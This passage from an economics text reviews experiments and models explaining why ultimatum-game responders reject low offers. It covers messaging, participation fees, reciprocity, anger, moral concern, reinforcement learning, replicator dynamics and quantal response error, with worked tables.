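| 20 per cent | 7 of 14 | 3 of 15 |
| Both | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |

Letting responders write roughly halved their rejection rate for low offers, although rejecting an offer cost them the same as before. For offers of 40 per cent, the rejection rate was about a tenth in both versions.

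Most of the messages about low offers were angry. Ten students who did not know the offers or decisions read them and judged that 15 of the 19 responders with low offers had expressed negative feelings. Several of these responders took the money anyway, including one who accepted $4 and wrote, "You are lucky I'm broke!"

The evidence is only suggestive, because it rests on 39 decisions. Xiao and Houser report a p-value of 0.04 from a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

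Messages change neither player's payoff, so inequity aversion can't explain the difference. Responders may refuse partly to tell the proposer what they think of him, and have less need to refuse when they can write it for free. But a rude message may also hurt him, in which case responders who wrote one were still punishing him, at a lower cost to themselves. Messages did not fully replace refusal, since all six responders who refused a low offer also wrote one.

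If messages and refusals are substitutes, raising the cost of refusing should reduce rejections more when responders can write, because a responder who can't write must either pay the higher cost or accept the offer without objecting.

### A fee that responders have already paid

In *Participation costs for responders can reduce rejection rates in ultimatum bargaining*, Wichardt, Schunk and Schmitz (2008) had responders decide whether to pay to take part in a mini-ultimatum game. The fee was lower than the payoff a responder could guarantee herself in the game, so a money-maximising responder would pay it. Responders rejected unfavourable offers significantly less often than in a standard game without the fee.

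By the time the offer arrives, the fee is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. Suppose the responder has paid $1 and receives an offer of $2. She ends up $1 ahead if she accepts and $1 behind if she refuses. Refusing therefore costs her $2, the same as it would have without the fee.

The fee makes no difference in Fehr and Schmidt's model either, even if the responder includes it when comparing herself with the proposer. If she accepts $2 from a $10 pie, she is $7 behind after the $1 fee, and her utility is 1 − 7α. If she refuses, she is $1 behind, and her utility is −1 − α. The gain from accepting is 2 − 6α, as in the classic game.

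Wichardt and colleagues suggest cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with each other or with their beliefs, as an explanation. Someone who has paid for a chance to earn money may find it awkward to turn the money down. Loss aversion could have a similar effect. If losses count double, losing $1 instead of gaining $1 feels like a difference of $3, so refusing seems to cost more than the actual $2.

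Selection could also lower the rejection rate without making anyone more willing to accept low offers. Responders who know they would refuse a low offer have a reason not to pay the fee, and the rate would fall if enough of them stayed out. Charging a compulsory fee to randomly chosen responders would rule this out.

### Reciprocity when refusing costs more

A reciprocal responder values making an unkind proposer lose money, and she values each dollar he loses more the worse she thinks he has treated her. She rejects an offer if this value is higher than the amount she gives up for each dollar he loses. She may therefore reject $2 when he could have offered $5, but accept $2 when his only alternative was to offer nothing.

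Reciprocity and inequity aversion both predict fewer rejections when rejecting costs more, but their predictions differ at high costs. The table shows what happens to a $2 offer from a $10 pie when rejecting it imposes an added cost on the responder alone.

| Added cost | Price of punishment | α needed for an inequity-averse responder to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.25 | above 0.33 |
| $1 | 0.375 | above 0.60 |
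| $3 | 0.625 | above 1.67 |
| $5 | 0.875 | above 7 |
| $6 | 1.00 | no α is high enough |
| $10 | 1.50 | no α is high enough |

At an added cost of $6, an inequity-averse responder ends up $6 behind the proposer whether she accepts or refuses, so she gains nothing by refusing. A reciprocal responder wants the proposer to lose money whether or not this narrows the gap. If she is resentful enough, she will pay more than a dollar to take a dollar from him. The classic game can't identify such a responder, because rejecting an offer of less than half always costs her less than a dollar for each dollar the proposer loses.

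Reciprocity also implies that the effect of a cost depends on the circumstances. If a proposer seems especially unkind because he could have split the money evenly, it should take a larger added cost to stop responders from rejecting his offer. An experimenter could test this by adding the same cost of rejection to different versions of Falk and colleagues' game.

Nicklisch and Wolff tested another prediction. They had 153 pairs of participants in Bonn divide 12 euros. A responder who refused an offer kept half of it in one treatment and a quarter in the other. She then chose the proposer's payoff at no further cost. For example, if she refused 4 euros, she kept 2 euros or 1 euro, depending on the treatment, and could leave him with nothing or with nearly all of the rest.

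Inequity aversion predicts that a responder who rejects an offer will give the proposer the same amount as she keeps. Most models of reciprocity predict that she will leave an unkind proposer with nothing, because reducing his payoff further costs her nothing. Inequity aversion accounted for 16 to 17 per cent of the behaviour in the two treatments, and these reciprocity models for 18 to 38 per cent. Many other responders left the proposer with more if he had offered more, but generally did not make the payoffs equal.

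When refusing cost more, about 20 per cent of responders seemed to switch from punishing by degrees to leaving the proposer with nothing. None of the models predicted this. One possible reason is that responders stop refusing middling offers when refusal becomes expensive. A responder who would have punished those offers mildly would then punish only the worst ones, so she would look harsher even though her feelings had not changed. Nicklisch and Wolff instead suggest that responders react to the situational pressure to accept, measured by the gap between a responder's best and second-best payoffs.

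One of Falk and colleagues' results is also hard to explain by reciprocity. Responders refused a low offer less often when the proposer could have offered them 8 instead than when he could have offered 5. A well-known model by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger predicts the opposite, because it treats a low offer as less kind if the proposer could have given the responder more. Responders seem to judge a proposer partly by what he would have had to give up to treat them better.

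### Anger from disappointed expectations

In Aina and colleagues' model, an offer frustrates a responder if it is less than she expected. The more frustrated or prone to anger she is, the more she will pay to make the proposer lose a euro.

The model can explain some of Falk and colleagues' results. Suppose responders knew how often proposers chose each split and planned to accept either one. When the alternative was an even split, they would have expected 0.69 × 5 + 0.31 × 2 = 4.07, so an offer of 2 would have fallen short by 2.07. When the alternative was an offer of 8, they would have expected 0.27 × 8 + 0.73 × 2 = 3.62, so the shortfall would have been 1.62. A responder willing to pay 0.15 per unit of frustration to take one unit from the proposer would pay up to 0.31 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Rejection costs her 0.25 for each unit it takes from the proposer, so she rejects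 only in the first case.

When there was no alternative, or the alternative gave the responder nothing, she could not have expected more than 2. The model therefore predicts no angry refusals in either case. Aina and colleagues also include inequity aversion, which could explain why some responders refused anyway, but not why twice as many refused when there was no alternative.

In one experiment, 352 students in Milan played a mini-ultimatum game. The proposer could choose a default division, which took effect automatically, or a greedy one, which the responder could refuse. The greedy offer was the same in every session, but the default gave the responder €8 in some sessions and €11 in others. A greedy offer should have disappointed responders more when the default was €11.

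Responders who saw the greedy offer before deciding refused it 49 per cent of the time when the default was €8, and 43 per cent when it was €11. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Lower expectations don't explain it, since responders on average thought the default 54 per cent likely in both cases. Aina and colleagues suggest that the greedy offer looked worse when the default was €8 because €8 was an even split.

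Other results from the experiment fit the theory better. Among responders who saw the greedy offer, those who refused it had thought the default 62 per cent likely, and those who accepted it had thought it 42 per cent likely. But someone who thinks an even split is the only decent choice may both expect it and punish anyone who doesn't make it, without being angry that their expectation was disappointed. The comparison between the two defaults avoids this problem because the experimenters set the amounts, but it doesn't support the theory.

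Responders also refused more often when they saw the offer than under the strategy method. The theory predicts this because an imagined offer cannot disappoint anyone. Chen and Schonger, however, found the opposite.

Experiments on timing provide better evidence for anger of some kind. Aina and colleagues cite studies in which responders accepted more low offers after a delay and rejected more offers under time pressure. A delay gives anger time to fade without changing the payoffs or the proposer's intentions.

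Angry responders, like reciprocal ones, refuse less often when refusing costs more, but no particular cost is certain to stop them all from refusing. Blount's results suggest that anger requires blame as well as disappointment, because a random procedure can disappoint a responder as much as a person can.

### Moral rules and moral concern

In the Slovak and Indian experiments, responders rejected offers less often as the stakes rose, which suggests that few people follow a strict rule of rejecting low offers whatever the cost.

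Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe model moral concern more flexibly, as a weight, κ, on the payoff a person would get if everyone acted as she does. Her actual payoff has a weight of 1 − κ, and α works as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. If her utility is linear in money, and she would herself offer at least as much as she demands, her minimum acceptable share is

α/(1 − κ + 2α).

With an α of 1, she demands $3.33 of a $10 pie when κ is zero and $4.00 when κ is one half. The condition about her own offer is realistic, since it holds for 91 of 96 participants in an earlier experiment by the model's estimates.

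If refusing also costs her c, as a share of the pie, the same reasoning gives a minimum of

(α − c(1 − κ + α))/(1 − κ + 2α).

An added cost of $1 lowers her minimum acceptable offer from $4.00 to $3.40 when κ is one half, and from $3.33 to $2.67 when it is zero. She stops refusing altogether at an added cost of $6.67 when κ is one half, and $5 when it is zero. A moral responder of this kind therefore demands more and is somewhat less sensitive to cost, but she still accepts any offer if the cost of rejecting it is high enough.

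The model may also explain why the proposer's alternatives matter. A responder who would offer an even split herself can refuse $2 and still want everyone to act as she does. If the proposer has no alternative, she would have to make the same offer in his place, and if everyone refused it as she does, nobody would get anything. This gives her a reason to accept that she doesn't have when an even split is possible. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite related evidence from Çelen and colleagues, who found in 2017 that responders are less likely to refuse offers higher than those they would have made themselves.

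## Whether rejections are mistakes that experience removes

In explanations based on reciprocity, anger or moral concern, the responder refuses on purpose. A defender of the money-maximising prediction can reply that refusing $1 is a mistake, and that people are slow to stop making it because it costs them so little. Proposers lose far more when an offer fails, so they learn sooner to avoid low offers. On this account, the players want only money, but the experiment ends before they have finished learning how to earn the most.

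### Learning from payoffs

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, simulated players who repeat whatever has paid well. The pie is 10, the proposer can offer 1 to 9, and the responder has a minimum acceptable offer from 1 to 9. Each player therefore has nine plans and gives each plan a weight. A round has three steps:

1. Each player picks a plan at random, with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of that player's weights.
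2. They play and collect their payoffs.
3. Each adds the payoff to the weight of the plan just used.

Suppose each player's nine weights start out equal and add up to 10, so each plan has an 11 per cent chance. If the proposer offers 3 and the responder accepts, he adds 7 to the weight of that offer, raising its chance to 48 per cent. She adds only 3 to the weight of the plan she used, raising its chance to 32 per cent. If he offers 1 and she accepts, her plan's chance rises to only 19 per cent. If she refuses, neither player's weights change.

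A responder can even strengthen a threat she never carries out. If her minimum is 4 and she receives an offer of 5, she adds 5 to the weight on that minimum, and the chance that she uses it again rises to 41 per cent. A minimum of 1 would have earned her just as much, but it gains no weight because she wasn't using it.

As the weights add up, each new payoff matters less and learning slows. Roth and Erev ran 100 simulations from random starting weights. In one version, players dropped any plan whose chance of being chosen fell below 1 per cent. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer was 1 in only five simulations and 4 in 23 simulations. In another version, players sometimes tried neighbouring plans and gradually forgot old payoffs. Offers then fell to 2 in 80 simulations and to 1 in another 12. They reached 1 in all five simulations that ran for a million rounds. A person who played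 ten games a day would need 27 years to complete 100,000 rounds.

The model also reproduces some differences between real groups. Roth and three colleagues had people in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States play ten rounds with changing partners. At first, proposers in all four countries most often proposed an even split. By the tenth round, those in Slovenia and the United States still did, but Israeli proposers most often kept 60 per cent. Roth and Erev gave simulated players starting weights that matched the first two rounds in each country. The simulated Israelis typically moved to keeping 60 per cent by the fourth round, while the simulated Slovenians typically had not done so after 1,000 rounds.

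However, these starting weights include the refusals people made in the first two rounds, so the model can explain why refusals last but not why responders refuse in the first place.

### Threats that cost nothing to keep

A smaller example shows how much faster proposers learn. Suppose proposers can offer only $1 or $4 from a $10 pie, every responder accepts $4, and half refuse $1. Offering $1 earns $4.50 on average and offering $4 earns $6, so switching to $4 gains a proposer $1.50. A responder who starts accepting $1 gains $1, but only when somebody offers it.

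| Proposers who offer $1 | Proposer's average gain from switching to $4 | Responder's average gain from accepting $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 10 per cent | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| 1 per cent | $1.50 | $0.01 |

As proposers learn to avoid low offers, responders lose the reason to learn to accept them. Gale and colleagues model both groups' learning with the replicator dynamic, a rule from evolutionary biology under which a plan spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its population. If 70 per cent of proposers start by offering $4 and half of responders start by refusing $1, all proposers end up offering $4, while 42 per cent of responders would still refuse $1. No proposer gains by switching to $1, because $4 is the better offer as long as more than a third of responders would refuse $1.

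The outcome depends on how the players behave at the start. If only half of proposers offer $4 at first, that share rises to 83 per cent, but by then only a third of responders refuse $1. Low offers become profitable again, responders learn to accept them, and play ends at the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In this example, nobody tries a plan that has died out. Gale and colleagues therefore added players who misread the game and choose at random, so that low offers never disappear entirely. With a pie of 40 units, the most common offer settled at 7 when one player in a hundred on each side made such errors, and at 9 when responders made them ten times as often as proposers. It fell to 2 when proposers made them ten times as often as responders. Responders learn to accept low offers when they see them often, but errors by responders mean that some low offers are still rejected.

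Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be more careless than proposers, because responders have less at stake when offers are low. When the researchers let error rates fall as the stakes rose, the offer settled at 9, or 22.5 per cent of the pie, for every error level they tried. They warn against taking that figure literally, since it depends on which errors people make. More generally, they find that money-seeking players can settle near a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame-perfect and stay there for a very long time.

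The best-shot game provides some support for the view that experience removes rejections. Two players can pay for a shared good, but only the larger contribution counts. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second pays for the good and earns 42 cents. The second player could refuse to pay and leave both with nothing, giving up 11 cents for each dollar the first player lost. Yet Roth and Erev report that the equilibrium outcome was the most common one by the tenth round. An inequity-averse second player with an α above 0.13 should have refused.

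In Gale and colleagues' simplified version, the first player does better by contributing nothing as long as more than 11 per cent of second players are willing to pay. In their two-offer ultimatum game, a low offer is worthwhile only if more than 67 per cent of responders accept it. Proposers therefore have much more reason to stop making low offers before responders have learned to accept them.

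But responders at these fair equilibria almost never reject an offer, because proposers no longer make offers that responders would reject. Gale and colleagues accept that rejections can only be temporary in their model. Like Osborne, they attribute the first rejections to habits from everyday bargaining.

They also doubt that people's talk of fairness explains much. In an earlier bargaining experiment, Binmore and colleagues steered groups towards different divisions, and players afterwards tended to call fair whatever division their group had settled on. This makes statements about fairness weak evidence of a fixed preference, but it doesn't show that refusals are mistakes.

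### Errors that become rarer when they cost more

A responder might also make mistakes at a steady rate, without learning. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended to games with successive moves in 1998, players choose better-paying actions more often but not always, and they allow for one another's errors. In the common logit version, a responder who cares only about money refuses with probability

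1 / (1 + e^(λ × cost of rejecting)).

The number λ measures how precisely she chooses. At zero she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. With a λ of 1 per dollar, the rule gives these chances of refusal:

| Offer from $10 | Classic game | Refusing costs the responder an extra $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 per cent | 27 per cent |
| $1 | 27 per cent | 12 per cent |
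| $3 | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |

The added dollar cuts the odds of refusal by the same factor, about 2.7, at every offer. Suppose a proposer wants to maximise his money, knows the chances of refusal and can offer only whole dollars. His best offer in the classic game is $2, which earns him $7.05 on average. With the added cost, his best offer is $1. Quantal response can therefore explain positive offers, occasional rejections and a response to cost without assuming that anyone cares about fairness. It also fits the direction of the Slovak results, where higher stakes reduced rejections.

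Random error of this kind can't explain why responders refuse some offers most of the time. At most it makes them choose at random, so a money-maximising responder refuses a positive offer less than half the time, whatever the value of λ. Yet Güth and Kocher's survey reports acceptance rates close to zero for the lowest offers. Gale and colleagues' model has a similar limit. If the low offer in their two-offer game is profitable enough, more than half of responders must be ready to refuse it to deter proposers from making it. Random errors only push responders towards an even mix, so the fair equilibrium disappears.

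This limit applies only to responders who have seen the offer. Suppose a responder names a whole-dollar minimum in advance and is sure that the proposer will offer $5. She expects to earn the same with any minimum from $0 to $5, so if she is careless she might name any of the six. If she picks among them at random, the chance that her minimum would refuse $1 is two in three, because four of the six are above $1. High minimums under the strategy method are therefore weaker evidence against the error account than refusals of actual offers.

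### Responders with more experience

If refusals are mistakes, practice should reduce them at every positive offer. Cooper and Dutcher examined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly with changing partners. They found that responders accepted high offers more often as they gained experience, which fits this account, but also refused low offers more often, which is evidence against it.

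Practice could produce both trends if responders dislike getting less than the proposer and choose more precisely over time, because they would then mistakenly accept fewer low offers and mistakenly reject fewer high ones. For example, a responder with an α of 0.5 values an offer of $2 from a $10 pie at −1 and an offer of $4 at 3. If her λ rises from 0.5 to 1, her chance of refusing $2 rises from 62 to 73 per cent, while her chance of refusing $4 falls from 18 to 5 per cent.

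Cooper and Dutcher also found that responders were less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been higher. Greater precision doesn't explain this result, which one would expect if past offers shape what people think they deserve. They compared fixed preferences over the distribution of money, adaptive learning and reciprocity, and found that reciprocity fitted best.

*Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Abbink, Bolton and Sadrieh, 2001) compared learning with punishment more directly, using punishment and reward versions of the game. The discussion-paper version reports patterns that punishment can explain but learning alone cannot. Play differed systematically between the versions of the game from the start, and these differences carried over into later rounds. A learning model can explain the carry-over but not the initial differences, because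 the players had not yet learned anything. A replication in Japan, *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰*, broadly supported these results, with some differences.

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, followed responders over 16 rounds in Jena. The 288 students played in pairs, with a new partner each round, and each pair had 12 euros to divide. A rejection left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. One third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game in which responders set a minimum that proposers couldn't see. In a second version, the responder first committed to a minimum, and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In a third version, both players committed at the same time, each to a minimum share for themselves.

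In the ordinary game, responders lowered their minimums by about 4 cents a round, or 60 cents over the session. The learning account predicts a decline, but at this pace the minimums would need roughly another hundred rounds to reach zero. Learning may not be the cause, since proposers were asking for about 3 cents more each round, and Cooper and Dutcher's results suggest that people accept more readily after receiving poor offers. Because proposers' demands rose about as fast as responders' minimums fell, agreement did not become more common.

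When players could commit, almost all pairs agreed by the end. In the final round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game if only the responder could commit, and 26 points more likely if both could. Many refusals in the ordinary game therefore seem to start with a mistake by the proposer, who must guess the responder's minimum and sometimes guesses too low.

The commitments are hard to explain by money alone. A responder who commits first could demand 10 of the 12 euros and leave the proposer with the 2 he would get anyway, but nobody did, and most asked for about half. When both sides could commit, proposers also claimed half, although a proposer gains nothing by committing before he sees the responder's demand. Chlaß and Miettinen point out that quantal response predicts bolder commitments from responders than from proposers, but the two sides' commitments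 were indistinguishable in the last round. They think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit the results better.

### How many refusals error can explain

The first two rounds in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States allow a rough estimate, because responders there replied to actual offers. The table adds up Roth and Erev's counts for those rounds. The last column gives the logit rule's predictions for money-maximising responders, with λ chosen to match the observed refusals of roughly even splits.

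| Offer, as a share of the pie | Refused | Predicted by error alone |
|---|---|---|
| about 50 per cent | 16 of 105 (15%) | 15% |
| about 40 per cent | 11 of 57 (19%) | 20% |
| about 30 per cent | 13 of 25 (52%) | 26% |
| about 20 per cent | 8 of 13 (62%) | 33% |
| about 10 per cent or less | 8 of 13 (62%) | 42% |

Error alone predicts the number of refusals of offers around 40 per cent almost exactly, but it predicts too few refusals of lower offers. Responders refused 29 of the 51 offers of about 30 per cent or less, whereas error alone predicts about 16 refusals. This estimate makes a generous allowance for error because it counts every refusal of an even split as a mistake. It is also imprecise, because there are few low offers and the same responders appear in both rounds.

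Results from the impunity game suggest that mistakes explain a smaller share of rejections. In Utrecht, responders refused unequal offers only a fifth as often in that game as in the ultimatum game. If all the refusals in the impunity game were mistakes, and mistakes were equally common in both games, they would explain about a fifth of the ultimatum refusals.

Error and incomplete learning may therefore account for between a fifth and a little over half of the rejections of low offers. The rest show no sign of disappearing over the 10 to 16 rounds that players had in the four-country, Slovak and Jena experiments. Much longer experience might remove them, as it does in some of Roth and Erev's simulations, but Cooper and Dutcher's results are evidence against this.
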